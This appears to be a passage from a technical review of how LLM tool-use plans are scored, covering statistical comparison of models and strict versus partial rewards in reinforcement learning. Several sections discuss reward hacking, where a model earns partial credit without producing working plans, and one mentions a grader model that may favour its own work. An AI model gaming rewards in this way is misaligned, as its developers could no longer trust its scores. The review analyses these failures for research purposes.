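Plan and execution scores both rose in all six cases, which is good evidence that fixing the faults in a plan helps. But the execution scores rose much less. On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans from Gemini 2.5 Flash almost doubled, while its reward rose by only 7 points. Larger gains in plans also didn't always bring larger gains in execution. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4o's plans improved the most, but Qwen improved the most in execution.

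A correct plan was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Before revision, GPT-4o's reward on τ²-bench was 56 but 35% of its plans were correct, so at least 21 points came from tasks where its plan was judged wrong. The agent sees the results of its calls as it works and can depart from a bad plan. After revision, 83.5% of Gemini's plans were correct but its reward was 69, so it lost at least 14 points on tasks where its plan was judged right.

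Having a plan made little difference on ToolSandbox, where Qwen scored 80.7 without one and 79.1 with its first plan. On τ²-bench, planning first raised its reward from 47 to 58.

The experiment also has a weakness, because the critic could see a hidden solution or a description of the required result while it assessed each plan. Sun and colleagues told it not to reveal any steps, but even a general comment such as "the plan misses a prerequisite" might give the model a hint, so some of the improvement in execution could come from the hidden solution. A more direct test of the plan scores would take the first plans, before any criticism, and compare the success rates of those judged correct and those judged wrong.

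## Comparing and training models with strict and partial scores

Researchers use plan scores to rank models and to train them. For ranking, the score must separate good models from bad ones on a limited number of tasks, and for training, it must be one that a model can't raise without getting better at the job.

### How much of a lead is luck

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the two highest exact-match scores on DisasterBench, 73.39% with tree-of-thought and 72.53% with chain-of-thought. The difference is two tasks out of 233 (171 against 169).

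A different set of similar tasks would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change. For a yes-or-no score with a success rate of p on N tasks,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N).

A score of 73.39% on 233 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points. The 95% range is about two standard errors each way, or 68% to 79%. This range is probably too narrow because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. The urban anomaly detector appears in 55 of the 233 reference plans, so a model that misunderstands it could fail many tasks at once.

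The standard error also leaves out differences between runs. Chen and colleagues ran each combination of model and method once, and tree-of-thought involves random sampling, so a second run could easily erase a two-task lead. They expect their larger differences, often more than 5 points, to hold up in repeat runs.

Running a model repeatedly on the same tasks is not a substitute for testing it on more tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, or 200 attempts per setting. Its error estimates group the eight attempts at each task. If all eight attempts at each task had the same result, treating the 200 attempts as separate tasks would make the standard error almost three times too small.

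### Comparing models on the same tasks

If two scores came from separate sets of 233 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 4.1 points. But both Gemini results come from the same tasks, and a paired comparison uses this fact by ignoring the tasks on which both methods succeed or both fail. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first method gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

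difference = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

The published totals give b − c = 2 but not b or c. If the first method solved 12 tasks that the second missed, and the second solved 10 that the first missed, the difference would be 0.9 points with a standard error of 2.0. The best case for tree-of-thought is b = 2 and c = 0, but two equally good methods would produce a 2–0 split, in either direction, half the time. A 6–0 split would be fairly good evidence, since chance alone would split six tasks that way, in either direction, only 3% of the time.

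Comparing models without pairing their results question by question can hide real differences. Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)* ranks models on 198 questions that need a search engine and a Python interpreter. It places one model below another only if their 95% ranges don't overlap, so 19 models from 2024 and early 2025 share first place, with scores from 51.27% to 63.45%. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is about 2.5 standard errors, even when the two are treated as independent. A paired comparison would probably separate more of these models.

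### When partial credit needs fewer tasks

For a given average, a score between 0 and 1 varies most when every value is 0 or 1. Partial credit therefore has a smaller standard error than a yes-or-no score with the same average, but it can shrink the gap between models. The table compares two pairs of imaginary models whose steps succeed or fail independently. "Tasks needed" is the number of tasks each model must attempt for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, without pairing the models' scores by task.

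| Plan length | Step accuracy of the two models | Exact match: gap and tasks needed | Share of steps right: gap and tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 90% and 92% | 6.9 points, about 400 tasks | 2 points, about 330 tasks |
| 10 steps | 60% and 65% | 0.7 points, about 1,400 tasks | 5 points, about 75 tasks |

Partial credit helps a little in the first row, where most plans succeed, and far more in the second, where almost none do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recommends a weighted share of completed subtasks as the main score when agents almost never finish. Partial credit helps less if mistakes have a common cause. If each plan were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the two scores would be identical.

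On the single-turn tasks in *Bank-World*, the model Sol clearly led both Grok and Opus in average credit, but clearly led only Grok in full passes. Sol also graded that comparison, so some of its lead may come from bias towards its own work.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reach a similar conclusion from eight agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. They recommend graded credit, and their case is strongest for tasks with a measurable result, such as the speed of a program. A higher grade on those tasks means a better product, but partial scores for plans can rise even when no more of the plans work.

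Measuring tool accuracy more precisely can't fix that. The program that always picks the right tools but guesses their parameters would score 100% on tool accuracy for any set of tasks, with no sampling error, yet none of its plans matched the reference.

### When the scores rank models in opposite orders

Suppose two models each answer four flood requests like the official's. Model X writes one perfect plan and makes plan B's mistake in the other three, sending unconverted data to the flood tool. Model Y writes two perfect plans and names entirely wrong tools in the other two.

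| Model | Fully correct calls in each plan | Average share of calls right | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 75% | 25% |
| Y | 3/3, 3/3, 0/3, 0/3 | 50% | 50% |

An official who runs the plans as written gets two flood maps from Y and one from X.

If e is a model's exact match and f is the average credit its failed plans earn, its average partial score is

e + (1 − e)f.

X has a lower e than Y but a much higher f. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, calculates strict and partial scores from the same checks, so a reader can work out f for each model.

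Real models can also rank differently under the two scores. When models write their plans directly in DisasterBench, Llama-3.3-70B leads the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 17 tasks on tool accuracy (142 to 125) but trails it by 17 on exact match (90 to 107). Each gap is only about 1.6 standard errors when results aren't paired by task, so neither ranking is certain. There is stronger evidence that Llama makes more mistakes after choosing the right tools. It did so in 52 plans, compared with 18 for Qwen. Across all 14 models, 7 of the 91 pairs swap order between the two scores, but the top two models stay the same.

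Tool accuracy gives no partial credit within a plan, so those swaps come from the fields it leaves out. Partial scores can also conflict. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) lists three, "ordered from strictest to loosest", starting with the share of checkpoints completed and ending with the share of steps. That order does not always hold. An agent that passes a one-step checkpoint and fails every step of a nine-step one gets 50% on the first score and 10% on the last.

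*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analysis, and their ranking hardly depends on the scoring formula. Under 11 other ways of combining the same components, the top three agents stay the same and no agent moves more than two places. These alternatives change weights, penalties and averages, so the result doesn't show that an all-or-nothing score would produce a similar ranking.

Strict scores aren't always a better guide to success than partial scores. In the NESTFUL results, Llama-3.1-8B with three worked examples had more complete matches than DeepSeek-V3 with one, but DeepSeek solved almost four times as many tasks. DeepSeek also had higher partial scores for functions, parameters and calls. Exact match is a good guide to success only when most working plans look like the reference.

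### Why an all-or-nothing reward can teach nothing

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the reward. Much of the work on tool use relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same request and the program compares each with the rest of the group:

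advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training pushes the model towards attempts with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing about which was closest. The same happens if they all succeed. When each of M attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a group with no signal is

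p^M + (1 − p)^M.

With four attempts, this is 12.5% when p is 50% and 96% when p is 1%. Values of p as low as 1% are common for long plans, because every step has to be right.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), which isn't about tools, compares several rewards on the same 6,000 training attempts, made in 1,000 groups of six. A yes-or-no reward would have been above zero for only 21 attempts, so at least 979 groups would have had no signal. A reward proportional to the number of points earned was above zero for 62% of attempts.

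### Earning credit without finishing

Partial credit fills these gaps, but a model can learn to collect it without ever producing a plan that works. Suppose a model can either write plan B every time or try something riskier that gives plan R half the time and useless calls otherwise. With credit for each correct call, plan B scores 0.67 and the riskier option averages 0.5, so training favours a plan that never works. With an all-or-nothing reward, plan B scores 0 and the riskier option still averages 0.5, so training favours the riskier option. Switching between strict and partial scores can therefore reverse what a model learns, just as it can reverse a ranking.

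Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that mediocre outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest version of their model, the push on an output is

its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model writes R 1% of the time, B 30% of the time and otherwise writes plans that earn nothing. If B earns two-thirds of a point, the average reward is 0.21 and training pushes the model towards B about 17 times as strongly as towards R. If B earns nothing, training pushes the model towards R and away from B. Shang and colleagues also show that credit for partly correct outputs can harm training when a model is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

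Their proof assumes that training accounts for every possible output, including rare ones. In practice, a group of four attempts would contain R only about 4% of the time. The all-or-nothing reward favors the right plan but usually provides no training signal. Partial credit provides a signal in nearly every group that contains B, but that signal often favors the wrong plan.

### ToolRL and Tool-N1

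Two papers from spring 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether strict or partial rewards work better for training tool use. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) adds up separate scores for tool names, parameter names and parameter values, rescales the total to run from −3 to 3, then adds a point for the right format. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point if the format, the tools and all the arguments are right, and otherwise 0.

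Qian and colleagues tested their reward against stricter versions. The table shows overall accuracy, as a percentage, on version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Reward for correctness | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for each matching name and value | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Sets of names must match exactly, with credit for each value | 40.71 | 52.06 | 39.82 |
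| All of a call's arguments must match | 37.65 | 51.36 | 38.62 |
| Everything must match | 36.72 | 51.40 | 35.95 |

The most detailed reward produced the best results for all three models, but by less than a point for Qwen2.5-3B. For the smallest model, the biggest change was in recognising when no tool fits the request, where accuracy fell from 56% to 12% under the strictest reward. Its accuracy on one set of ordinary calls fell only from 78% to 76%. Every version of these models scored below 6% in conversations with several turns, so the experiment provides little evidence about long plans.

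Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their yes-or-no reward gave an average score of 84.82% on the leaderboard's single-turn tasks. Adding 0.2 points to the reward for the right format lowered the score to 83.74%, and adding another 0.2 for the right function names lowered it to 82.58%. They attribute the drops to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task. That is plausible, but the scores alone don't show it. If the test had about 2,350 tasks, like the single-turn set that Agarwal and colleagues graded, the first drop is only about one standard error, treating the two scores as independent.

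The two results don't contradict each other directly, because the experiments differ in several ways:

- Qian and colleagues compared rewards on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with 4,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues used a larger model and drew on nearly 70,000.
- The partial credit that Zhang and colleagues tested never covers arguments, so a model gains nothing by getting three values right instead of two.
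- The scores of Qian and colleagues include conversations and requests that no tool fits, while those of Zhang and colleagues cover single-turn calls.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that the larger model already succeeded often. It averaged 67.5% before training, so groups in which every attempt failed may have been rare and partial credit had less to add. Both teams split multi-step examples into separate decisions about what to call next, so neither tested an all-or-nothing reward for a whole plan, where success would be much rarer.

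### Controlled comparisons from 2026

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared strict and partial rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same 4,000 examples. It also tested a gated reward, which gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the parameter names are also right, and a final 0.3 if the values are right too.

| Predicted call | ToolRL, from −3 to 3 | Tool-N1 | Gated |
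|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, right city, wrong date | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong tool, right city and date | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything right | 3 | 1 | 1 |

ToolRL's published reward formula scores the first two mistakes equally. The gated reward gives no credit for arguments passed to the wrong tool. But it doesn't penalise extra calls, and it keeps the best match for each reference call, so a model that guessed three dates in three calls would get full marks if one was right.

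The results, as percentages, favour the gated reward.

| Reward used in training | API-Bank | Berkeley leaderboard, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.48 | 41.97 |
| Yes-or-no | 60.47 | 53.91 |
| ToolRL | 64.32 | 57.73 |
| Gated | 66.67 | 59.62 |

This is better evidence for partial credit than either earlier paper provides, but the margins on API-Bank, a test with 73 tools, are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 597 questions, which would mean the model trained with the gated reward answered 14 more questions correctly than the one trained with ToolRL's reward. When Liu and colleagues also chose training examples by difficulty, ToolRL's lead over the yes-or-no reward on API-Bank shrank from 3.9 percentage points to 0.5, while the gated reward's score rose to 72.19%.

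The amount of training data may matter more than the reward. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained models with a yes-or-no reward, but Zhang and colleagues used far more examples. Their model scored 89.25% on the leaderboard's synthetic single-turn tasks, compared with 77.50% for Liu and colleagues' model.

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for whole conversations on the shop tasks in τ²-bench. For each of five random seeds, they collected one batch of attempts from Qwen3-14B and trained every version on it for a single update. The partial reward measured how much of the database ended up correct.

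| Reward | Average partial score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Yes-or-no | 0.484 |
| Partial | 0.563 |
| Partial, rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0.560 |

The yes-or-no reward made the model worse on four of the five seeds. These results are partial scores, which could favour the model trained on partial credit, but that model also completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks than the yes-or-no version. The gap of 0.079 has a wide 95% range, from 0.009 to 0.149, even though the comparison is paired. Three reward levels produced 96% of the gain, so a grader may only need to distinguish failure, partial success and success.

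In other comparisons, partial credit gives no benefit or does worse than strict scoring. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to use tools when answering questions. The model averaged 48.2% when rewarded for overlapping words in the answer and 48.0% when rewarded only for exact matches. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a yes-or-no reward for physics problems because its five-part alternative also rewards formatting. Qian and colleagues favour partial credit, but when they gave format as much weight as correctness, the accuracy of all three models fell by 1 to 7 points.

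### Which steps should get the credit

Training with a partial reward for a whole task still requires working out which steps earned it. Zhou and colleagues first gave every turn in a conversation the same credit. When they instead credited the turns where the database improved, the average score fell from 0.563 to 0.510. Crediting random turns lowered the score by about as much.

They attribute this to the structure of the tasks. To exchange an order, for example, an agent has to look up the customer, the order and the new product before it changes anything. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came in one turn, usually the last, even though a successful attempt took five to eight calls. Rewarding only that turn gave no credit for the necessary lookups.

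*ProCredit* (2026) seems to find the opposite, since crediting each turn worked best among the options it tested. This method beat spreading each turn's reward over its tokens by 8.3 points in task completion for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. But *ProCredit* also credits each turn with the progress that follows it, so an early lookup shares in the reward for the final change. When Zhou and colleagues tried this kind of reward on a smaller model, it did as well as giving every turn equal credit.
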